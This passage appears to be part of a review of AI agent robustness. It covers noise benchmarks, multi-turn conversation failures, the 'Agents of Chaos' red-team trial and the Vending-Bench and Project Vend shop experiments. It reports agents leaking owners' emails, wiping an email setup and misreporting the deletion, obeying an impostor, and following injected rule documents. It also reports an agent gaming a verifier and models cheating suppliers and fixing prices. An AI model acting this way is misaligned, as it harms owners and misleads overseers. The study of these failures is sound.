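The simulated user may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited control over how it behaves, so user noise may not always appear as intended. On VitaBench, the average fell from 41% to 33% with user noise and to 32% with tool noise. The large gap on τ²-Bench may therefore depend on its tasks as much as on the kind of noise.

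According to the paper, contradictory requests were the most harmful user noise, and outright failures were the most harmful tool noise. Agents coped better with missing or superfluous data. But the detailed results behind this ranking look unreliable. In the airline tasks, each model's score with boundary probing is identical to its score with no noise, which is more likely a copying error than a real result.

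In most models, noise did the most damage in the middle of a task. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle they tend to accept new input as fact and build on it. A test that breaks a tool only on the first call would miss much of this effect.

### A phone that keeps receiving messages

AgentNoiseBench alters what an agent reads, but its environment stays still until the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while they work. The phone has twelve apps, including email, chat, calendar, shopping and taxi apps, which provide 101 tools in total. Each simulated owner's contacts, old conversations and appointments total 400,000 to 800,000 tokens.

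A program schedules events, such as a friend's reply one minute after the start. The simulated clock advances by the time the model takes to write, and new emails and messages wait in a queue until the agent's next step. The agent can also call a waiting tool, which skips the simulation ahead to the next event so that long pauses don't have to run in real time.

Gaia2 has 800 scenarios written by people, divided equally among five abilities. Three of them are relevant here:

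- **Execution:** the agent makes a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
- **Adaptability:** something happens as a result of the agent's actions, and the agent has to revise its plan.
- **Time:** the agent has to act at the right moment.

For the Noise tests, Froger and colleagues took 160 of these scenarios and made the phone less reliable. Tools fail at random, and the format of a tool call can change, so a call that used to work stops working. Irrelevant events, such as spam emails, arrive during the task.

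### Checking every change the agent makes

For each scenario, people wrote down the smallest set of changes that would complete the task. A program, the verifier, compares the agent's actions with that list. It ignores actions that only read information, so the agent can search as much as it likes. It checks the changes in several ways:

1. The agent must use each tool that changes something exactly as often as the list requires.
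2. Each change must match one on the list. Details such as an email's ID number must be identical, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is close enough.
3. The agent must not make a change before the changes it depends on.
4. If the task sets a time, the agent must act within a window around it.

An agent that sends one unnecessary email therefore fails the scenario, which makes Gaia2 much stricter about spamming than the τ²-Bench telecom tasks. But an agent that never sends a required email also scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish spamming from freezing.

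The verifier can also reject outcomes that a user would accept. It fails an agent that creates a calendar event in the wrong place and then fixes it, or one that writes to a friend in the phone's other messaging app.

Within these rules, the verifier is accurate, agreeing with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model that received the same criteria and judged each run as a whole. Its weak point was the language model that checks wording. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as the reward in training, an agent learned to send long strings of nested code instead of an answer, and that model accepted them. An extra check on the style of messages stopped this behavior.

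The table shows the percentage of scenarios that agents completed, averaged over three attempts. GPT-5 appears at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 62.1 | 42.1 | 31.2 | 8.5 |
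| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 57.9 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 0.8 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42%, averaged over all the abilities and added conditions. These models date from 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing conditions.

The Execution and Noise columns cover different tasks, so the gap between GPT-5's scores of 69% and 35% doesn't measure the effect of noise. A separate experiment did measure it, by running Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 160 scenarios at every noise level. The model completed 31% of them with no noise, 35% with low noise, 24% at the standard level and 8% at the high level. A few faults made no clear difference, but frequent faults cut the completion rate by about three quarters. Any single figure for the effect of noise therefore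 depends on how much of it the researchers added.

### How a stronger model can lose to the clock

In one Time scenario, the user asks the agent to message the colleagues they are meeting today and find out who will order a cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. The verifier accepts an order from 5 seconds before the three-minute mark to 25 seconds after it.

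Suppose one model takes 5 seconds per step and a more careful one takes 25, with time measured from when the agent sends the messages.

| Step | Fast model finishes | Careful model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three minutes | 3:00 | 3:00 |
| Check for replies | 3:05 | 3:25 |
| Look up the cab options | 3:10 | 3:50 |
| Order the cab | 3:15 | 4:15 |

The window closes at 3:25, so the careful model is too slow and fails even if it orders the right cab. It could still succeed if it looked up the options during the wait and relied on notifications to learn of any replies, because placing the order would then be the only step left at 3:00.

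GPT-5's results follow this pattern. Increasing its reasoning more than doubled its Execution score but reduced its Time score from 5% to zero. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time models spent thinking, GPT-5 at high reasoning went from last place on the Time tasks, with 0%, to first, with 34%. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8% to 27%.

Slowness was only part of the problem, because even at the best of these scores, about two thirds of the tasks went unsolved. Letting agents call several tools at once didn't help much either. With this change, GPT-5 at low reasoning finished each Time scenario 207 seconds faster on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should respond quickly to routine events and reason at length only about difficult ones.

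A model's score on such a test also depends on the company running the model, since a busy server makes any model slower. Froger and colleagues adjust the simulated clock so that outages and usage limits don't count against the model. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which tests newer agents on 128 *Gaia2* scenarios, counts every timeout and missing result as a failure. A user waiting for a cab would probably count them as failures too, but a researcher comparing models has reason to exclude outages and usage limits.

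### Adapting after the first plan

Adaptability scenarios have a fixed structure. In one, the user asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend, Kaida. The agent sets it up and reports back. Kaida then replies that she would rather see a different property at another time, so the agent has to replace the listing and reschedule. The agent also receives other messages that look relevant but aren't.

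The best score was 42%, and the other 58% of attempts include ordinary mistakes as well as failures to adapt to the change. The simulation delivers Kaida's reply only if the agent completed the first part correctly, so an agent that set up the wrong viewing failed before anything changed.

The user's instructions also make the task easier than it might be in real life, because they cover what the agent may do if Kaida suggests something else. Without that guidance, the agent would have to decide whether to reschedule by itself or ask the user first. Asking too often would annoy the user, but waiting for permission might mean losing the viewing.

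### A clear request that arrives in pieces

Noise isn't necessary to confuse a model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete requests and split each into pieces that together contained the same information. One of them is a maths problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight:

- How long before Jay is ready?
- He is preparing for a fight with his sister.
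- He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
- He wants 60 of them.
- Two melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains twelve an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will get three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

A simulated user revealed at most one piece of a request per turn. Fifteen models worked on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten conversations for each request. They performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole request at once. Splitting the request did little harm in itself, since models kept 95% of their original performance when the pieces arrived together as a list.

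The test is lenient in counting a conversation as a success as soon as any of the model's answers is correct. Few people reveal a request in such small pieces, so in that respect the test is harder than ordinary use. But in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and colleagues traced the losses to four behaviors. Models answered too early, relied on their own wrong answers, gave more weight to the first and last turns than to the middle ones, and wrote long replies full of assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

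### Lost ability or lost consistency?

To find out whether models had become less able or less consistent, Laban and colleagues compared the ten scores, *S*, that a model earned on each request:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

*P*₉₀ is the score that the model reaches or exceeds in about its best tenth of runs, and *P*₁₀ is the score that it reaches or falls below in about its worst tenth. They call *A* aptitude and *U* unreliability. When requests came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models mostly become less consistent rather than less able.

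That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six kinds of task score each answer as either 0 or 100. Suppose a model solves one of these problems in all ten runs when it gets the whole request at once, but in only three of ten when the request comes in pieces. Its average falls from 100 to 30, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Its aptitude stays at 100 because its best runs still succeed, so by this measure the model has lost no ability even though it now fails most of the time. Users would notice the average more than aptitude or unreliability.

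Lowering temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, didn't solve the problem. Reducing it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the model received the whole request at once, but left it at about 30 when the request came in pieces. A small difference in one reply can change what the simulated user reveals next, and the conversations then diverge.

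### What newer models and remedies change

Newer models do only slightly better on this test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated it with newer models and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%. Results improved most on Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kinds of task on five models. When requests came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, and 19 to 22 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. The comparison used only one conversation per request, so it can't show whether the newer models have also become more consistent.

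They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 3 points, but scores rose by 22 points on tasks that require calls to other software and fell by 13 on programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. Among tasks scored as right or wrong, replacing the replies turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues edited single replies and ran 60 of the most influential edits three times, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect each time.

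A harness could instead repeat what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on four kinds of task. The model scored 93% when it got each request whole and 59% when the request was split across several messages. Repeating all the earlier messages with each new one raised the lower score to 65%. Summarizing the whole request once, at the end, raised it to 77% instead, but in a real conversation there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last.

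Training has worked better, at least for a small model. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait while information was missing, then answer as they would have if given the complete request at once. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on requests delivered in pieces rose from 45% to 72%. Waiting has no downside in this test because the simulated user always supplies the remaining pieces. Real people may never send the missing detail, so a model trained this way could keep waiting and never answer.

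### Are stronger models also more robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not closely related. They found that reasoning models often treated noise as an important clue and built an argument around it that looked logical. They attribute this to training data, which developers usually clean so thoroughly that models rarely see noise.

Their main results suggest a stronger link, at least for faulty tools. On τ²-Bench, models with higher clean scores tended to lose a smaller share of that score to tool noise, with a correlation of about −0.5. Reasoning models lost 31% on average, and the others lost 38%. The fairest comparison is between versions of the same model family with and without reasoning, and the reasoning version lost a smaller share in six of eight such pairs. On search tasks, however, reasoning models lost more, about 22% of their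 score compared with about 18% for the others. So reasoning seems to help when an agent can question a customer or try another tool, but perhaps not when it has to piece together an answer from documents.

General ability helped less in the test that split requests into pieces. In the original experiment, both strong and weak models lost roughly 30% to 40%, and some weak models lost more. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Grok 4.5 scored highest with whole requests, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less when the requests were split.

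A developer choosing a model cares more about its score under noise than about the proportion of its score lost to noise, and stronger models usually score higher under noise. Time pressure is the clearest exception. In *Gaia2*, the reasoning setting that gave GPT-5 its best result with spam and broken tools also kept it from completing any Time tasks.

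## A two-week live trial with testers who tried to break the agents

In the experiments above, researchers decided in advance what would go wrong, but in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) left that to their testers. They gave six agents working email accounts and computers, put them in group chats, and let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks in February 2026. Some testers made ordinary requests, and others tried to deceive the agents or waste their resources. Ten of the report's eleven main cases are failures, and one is a successful collaboration between agents. Five more cases describe attacks that failed or risks that an agent noticed by itself.

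### Owners, non-owners and displayed names

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a language model to chat and email, stores its memories in text files and runs scheduled jobs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on the chat platform Discord. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a separate server.

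An agent's owner is the person who sets it up, controls its machine and can change its permissions. A non-owner is anyone else who writes to it. The displayed identity is the name beside a message, which Discord users can change at any time, though each account also has a permanent ID number. Muses-Bench stated everyone's authority as a number in the prompt, but these agents had to work out who was writing and what that person was allowed to ask for. OpenClaw's instructions to the model identify its owner, but the model can't verify that a message comes from that person.

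According to the project's website, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), the agents were also supposed to help any researcher who asked. Helping a non-owner was therefore not disobedience in itself. The most important cases are those where the help harmed the owner or someone else.

### Five incidents in five days

On 6 February, a non-owner complained to Ash about a lost email, turned down its suggestions and claimed to be short of time. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it sent him the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Doug and Mira also ran commands for a non-owner and handed over files without consulting Andy, their owner. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with Andy, but gave away Andy's private email address when refusing.

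The next day, Ash disabled its own email. Natalie Shapira, the lead author, had sent it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash wrote that it would reply only by email, but it posted the reply in a public channel, which revealed that a secret existed. She then asked it to delete her email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Ash asked her twice, she agreed both times, and it wiped the email setup on its machine. Chris, its owner, had to reinstall the software and found the secret email still in the mailbox at the email provider.

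Ash did ask for confirmation before this drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion, not the person who would lose email access. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could have suggested changing the password instead. Some accounts exaggerate the damage. Northeastern University wrote in a news article about the study of agents "erasing entire email servers", but Ash removed only its local setup.

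On 8 February, testers targeted Jarvis, an agent whose fictional owner had a bank account number, a Social Security number and medical details in his emails. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number, but disclosed it with the other private details when the same person asked for whole emails. Asked to check that the list was complete, Jarvis increased it from 6 emails to 18. Its refusal seems to have depended on how the request was worded rather than on what the reply would contain. A harness that checks outgoing text against the recipient's permissions, like Harness-MU, could have blocked the disclosure under either wording.

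On the same day, a non-owner tried four ways to trap agents in endless activity:

1. Ash watched its files for changes, found that nothing more was happening and stopped after about three minutes.
2. Asked to monitor a file that each check would alter, Ash started two background programs with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete.
3. In a chat with Ash, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and posted its source code to compare the two. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
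4. Ash and Flux followed an instruction to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question.

In the first version of the report, Shapira and colleagues wrote that the fourth conversation ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They have since corrected the duration to about one hour, after which the agents shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the conversation going. The nine-day figure still appears in, for example, Infobae's *Agentes de caos* (2026), which was written to correct a viral post about the study.

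Two days later, a non-owner changed his display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where it had already refused his requests, Ash noticed that the account's ID did not match and refused again. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted him as Chris. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and gave the impostor administrative access. Including the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions might have prevented this on Discord. Other platforms, such as email, may not have an equally reliable ID.

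### When a conversation between agents dies out

Simple arithmetic shows why some exchanges between agents end by themselves and others don't. Let *r* be the average number of replies that each message triggers. One opening message leads to *r* replies, which lead to *r*² more, and so on. After *n* rounds, the expected total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^n.$$

If *r* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) however long the exchange runs.

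| Replies per message (*r*) | Expected new messages in round 10 | Expected total after 10 rounds | Expected total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 58 | 171 | no limit |

The instruction to Ash and Flux set *r* at exactly 1, because it required one reply to every message. Such an exchange continues until something changes the rule, and here the agents changed it by shutting down their scheduled jobs.

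An earlier exchange between the agents had looked endless because a person was prompting them every few messages. Their owner panicked and shut Flux down before this was discovered. If each message draws 0.8 replies on average (*r* = 0.8), each prompt produces an average of five messages, counting the prompt. The conversation would have died out if the person had stopped writing.

Larger groups make the problem worse. If *m* agents share a channel and each answers any given message with probability *q*, each message draws an average of *r* = (*m* − 1)*q* replies. Two agents that always answer each other have an *r* of 1, and eight have an *r* of 7. For the larger group's conversation to die out, each agent would have to ignore more than six messages in seven. In the meeting-scheduling experiments in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents tried to answer every message by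 default, so larger groups produced far more simultaneous replies. Giving them a group channel that delivered messages to everyone in the same order cut the number of messages by a factor of 3 to 10 for one model and 20 to 25 for another. But the first model tended to book fewer meetings with this channel, especially in larger groups, because agents could still write replies at the same moment.

A stop rule lowers *r*, the average number of replies per message. Suppose *r* is 1.2. If the rule makes agents ignore a quarter of the messages they would otherwise answer, *r* falls to 0.9 and the expected total is 10 messages. If they ignore half, *r* falls to 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5.

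A message budget leaves *r* unchanged until the budget runs out, then sets it to zero. Two agents with 20 messages each can send at most 40 in total, but if the budget renews every hour, they can send 960 a day. Budgets can also block messages that people need. A lunch agent that had used up its budget on small talk could not warn Mara that the restaurant had closed.

In one of the trial's routine problems, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering emails it had already answered. If it had checked every half hour, a single email could have drawn 48 replies a day. The researchers eventually restricted it to unread emails. This stop rule limits each email to one reply, but two agents following it could still write to each other forever, because every reply arrives as a new unread email. To bring *r* below 1, they would also have to leave some messages unanswered,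 for example by following a rule against replying to simple thanks.

### Reports that did not match the system

Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still at the provider. An automatic check of Ash's own machine would have found no email and wrongly confirmed the deletion, so a test has to check where the data is stored. Ash may have been honestly mistaken about what a local reset can delete. Shapira and colleagues make no claims about what the agents believed.

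Ash made several more inaccurate reports on 5 and 6 February. It had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them objected and rejected each remedy Ash offered, so Ash offered larger ones. It removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the conversation was still in its context. It then promised to leave the server, although only an administrator could remove it. It said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but still answered whenever somebody new wrote to it.

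Ash was both freezing and spamming, since it refused to help uninvolved people while posting messages that served no purpose. Part of the problem was the harness, which gave Ash no way to mute a conversation. OpenClaw let an agent respond to its half-hourly check-ins with a fixed code that the harness would not post. A similar option for ordinary messages would have let Ash stay silent. Chris eventually told Ash that it could stay, and Ash immediately dropped its promise to leave.

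False reports can also make a success look more secure than it is. Doug warned Mira that Shapira had sent both of them the same suspicious request about files. Mira had already complied, but it called this a lesson learned and said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files. Without a saved record, Mira might have complied again in its next session.

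### What the agents refused

The agents also resisted many attacks. Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even after Shapira told it that the exercise was harmless and had no victim. On the day it accepted the false "Chris", it also rejected more than 14 attempts to give it instructions disguised as system messages, coded text or pictures. Jarvis had disclosed a bank account number, but it repeatedly refused when the same non-owner asked it to change the number directly in the stored email.

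Earlier, on 3 February, a researcher had emailed Doug and Mira posing as Andy and claimed that someone else had taken over Andy's accounts. Neither agent believed the email, and both messaged Andy's Discord account for confirmation. Shapira and colleagues call this check circular, because a thief who controlled the account would also have claimed to be Andy. They add that the agents would have turned away a real owner who had lost access. Still, trusting an established account over an unknown email address was probably the safer choice. The agents had no independent way to reach Andy, such as a phone number he had given them beforehand.

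Some refusals and failures involved nearly the same request, so they are the closest the trial comes to a controlled comparison.

| What differed | Refused | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Jarvis, asked for a Social Security number | Jarvis, asked for the email that contained it |
| Action | Jarvis, asked to edit stored emails | Jarvis, asked to show them |
| Channel | Ash, approached by the false "Chris" in the old channel | Ash, approached by him in a new private channel |
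| Agent | Doug, asked to move a file | Mira, asked to move a file |

The agents were generally better at refusing requests that resembled well-known attacks than those that resembled ordinary office work. Ash would have scored very well on a safety test of obvious attacks.

An agent that refused a request could also comply with a later version of it. One non-owner persuaded Ash to follow a shared document of rules, then edited it to include harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time, but after each refusal the non-owner rewrote the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, until Ash complied. The 14 refusals in a row also don't rule out a substantial failure rate. An agent that gave in to 19% of such attempts would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 14, if the attempts were independent.

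The report describes the resisted attacks as failed experiments because the testers did not get the result they had predicted. According to the project website, this description reverses the finding, because the agents did the right thing in these cases.

### What one failure can prove

Shapira and colleagues argue that a single concrete failure is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, while claiming that a system is safe requires extensive evidence. For example, one leaked inbox disproves the claim that an agent will never leak its owner's emails. Security testers reason the same way when they try to break into a computer network. The researchers published many of the chat and session logs so others can check that the incidents happened as described.

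The argument doesn't show how likely a failure is. If an attack works 5% of the time and twenty people each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. An owner whose agent is open to many strangers should worry about a 5% risk, but we can't tell from one tester's success whether the risk is 5% or 90%. We also can't treat ten failures in sixteen cases as a failure rate, because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them had tried to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel weakness.

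The trial doesn't provide enough evidence to rank the two models. Kimi agents appear in most of the harmful cases, but Ash alone accounts for half of all sixteen cases, and testers did not give the Claude agents the same set of requests.

The trial also had no single-user control. Leaking emails to a stranger requires a second person, but some of the other failures might have occurred with only one. The background programs with no end condition and the repeated email replies both came after ordinary instructions. Ash might also have wiped its email setup if Chris had asked. Testing that would require giving identical agents the same request many times from the owner and many times from a non-owner.

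*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) comes closer to such a design, though it varies what the owner allows rather than who is asking. In its tests, the owner withdraws approval while an agent is working, or a fact the approval depended on changes. A program then checks the logs to determine whether each change the agent made was still authorised when it took effect. Each model had 36 runs with either event and 72 without, so the study can distinguish failures to respect a withdrawal from a general inability to do the task.

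The trial provides even less evidence about agents acting on their own, because people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently. Scheduled jobs also failed often until an OpenClaw upgrade, which is dated 10 February in the report and 8 February on the website. If the report's date is right, the conversation between Ash and Flux ran on unreliable scheduling software, so its length is weak evidence of how long a similar exchange would last on working software.

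### Faults of the setup and faults of the model

OpenClaw's maintainers objected that their software is a personal assistant for one user and that the researchers had deliberately used it in a way it was not built for. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow its security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The objection is a good reason not to treat the results as typical of OpenClaw on a private computer, but a less convincing reason to ignore them, because the software did not stop anyone from adding an agent to a group chat.

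The researchers distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. They classify the missing tool for deleting an email as contingent. They consider it a fundamental problem that a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell its owner's commands from commands inside a document. They also suspect that as long as agents fail to track who can see what, the agents will keep posting private information in public channels.

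The trial illustrates this distinction but doesn't test it, because nobody repeated the attacks after fixing the tools. The system around a model may be able to manage a weakness that is fundamental to the model. A harness could have stopped the impostor by comparing the account's ID with the owner's and blocking the deletion before the model made any decision, so Ash did not need to recognise Chris's writing style. That check would not have helped with the shared rule document, which Ash had voluntarily linked from its own memory.

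Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, but only because a tester had put that instruction in the rule document. Infobae corrected the viral post's larger misreading of the study, the claim that the agents had spontaneously become Machiavellian when they competed.

No one appears to have directly replicated the trial, but researchers have built repeatable security tests for the same type of agent, and *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reviews several of them. One project, ClawWorm, showed that harmful changes to an agent's configuration can survive restarts and spread to other agents, which makes Ash's rule document look less like an isolated accident. *AutoRedClaw* automatically generates ordinary tasks, malicious goals and the applications they need, then measures success by the system's state rather than the agent's report. Because these tests can run many times under fixed conditions, they can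 measure failure rates, which the live trial could not.

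## A shop run in simulation and for real customers

Running a small shop is one of the few jobs that AI agents have done both in a repeatable simulation and for paying customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses, built the simulation and then helped set up the live shops. Customers in the live shops could write to the agent as well as buy from it, while those in the original simulation could only choose whether to buy.

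### A vending machine with silent customers

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent's work has five parts:

1. Each morning, the agent receives a list of recent sales and a notice of any new email.
2. It searches for products and emails wholesalers. A language model writes their replies, using facts about the real companies.
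3. It orders goods, which arrive a few days later.
4. It tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, collect cash or change prices.
5. Once a day, a program calculates the sales.

The clock advances only when the agent acts. Each tool call moves it forward by 5 minutes to 5 hours, and if the agent chooses to wait, it moves to the next morning.

For each product, a language model estimates the normal daily sales *b*, a reference price *p*₀ and the elasticity *e*, which measures how strongly sales react to price. In simplified form,

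$$\text{daily sales} = b\left(1 + e\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right)m,$$

where *p* is the agent's price and *m* adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products. The program then adds random noise and caps sales at the stock in the machine.

Suppose a machine normally sells 8 cans a day at $2, with *e* = −1.5 and *m* = 1. Raising the price by 25% to $2.50 cuts sales by 37.5%, to 5 cans. If each can costs the agent $1, its daily profit falls from $8 to $7.50. These customers can put pressure on the agent only by buying less.

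The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, o3-mini $907 and GPT-4o $335. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing but still ended with $476, more than GPT-4o's average, because doing nothing costs only $2 a day. An agent that stops acting early can therefore score higher than one that keeps trading badly.

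Most failures began when an agent misunderstood a delivery. Agents tried to stock the machine on the morning an order was due, although the goods could arrive later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but one Sonnet agent declared the business closed, tried to report the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent emailed a supplier every day about goods that had already arrived, shortening its deadline for a refund from 30 days to one second. The agents spammed and froze even though no customers wrote to them.

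### Current scores and the Arena

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and scores an agent only on the money in its account at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

The table gives the results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each solo figure is an average of six runs, and the Arena figures cover four games.

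| Model | Solo | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three competitors earned less in the Arena than alone. Earnings fell 12% for Opus 5.5, 25% for Grok 4.7 and 27% for GPT-6 Sol. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the solo version, roughly four times the best score here.

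The models made some of the money by cheating. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Earlier Claude models behaved similarly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 avoided giving refunds and coordinated prices with competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

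A higher balance doesn't always mean a better shopkeeper. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than its predecessors but earned less. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending businesses, argues that final results show little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the job into a real office in San Francisco in spring 2025. For about a month, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small fridge, some baskets of goods and a self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) calls the agent Claudius. It had instructions to make a profit. Anthropic's employees could message it on Slack, a workplace chat platform, and Andon Labs supplied and stocked the goods.

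The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought many that it would sell for less than it paid. That purchase caused the sharpest fall in the shop's value.

Employees also persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes, and others then used those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

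Claudius also lost money in ways unrelated to generosity. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind, though accepting would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions. Like Ash in the two-week live trial, it was better at refusing recognisable misuse than ordinary-sounding requests that harmed its owner.

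### Adding a manager

In the second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business had expanded to serve Anthropic's staff in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks became rare.

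Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waiting times, but both were more realistic.

A second new agent, Clothius, designed clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a profit. The third, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Counting only discounts would therefore greatly overstate how effective Cash was.

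Cash, the manager, ran on the same model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, so it shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. The two sometimes messaged each other all night, drifting from sales to "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually reduced this with stronger instructions.

Claudius still accepted unsupported claims. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee said, without offering evidence, that his entire part of the organisation had chosen "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive.

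Customers also sometimes prevented mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a fixed-price contract for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A simulated shop with silent customers has neither this help nor the pressure from customers.

### Seventy journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions for three weeks, with a starting balance of $1,000. The newspaper described the test in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

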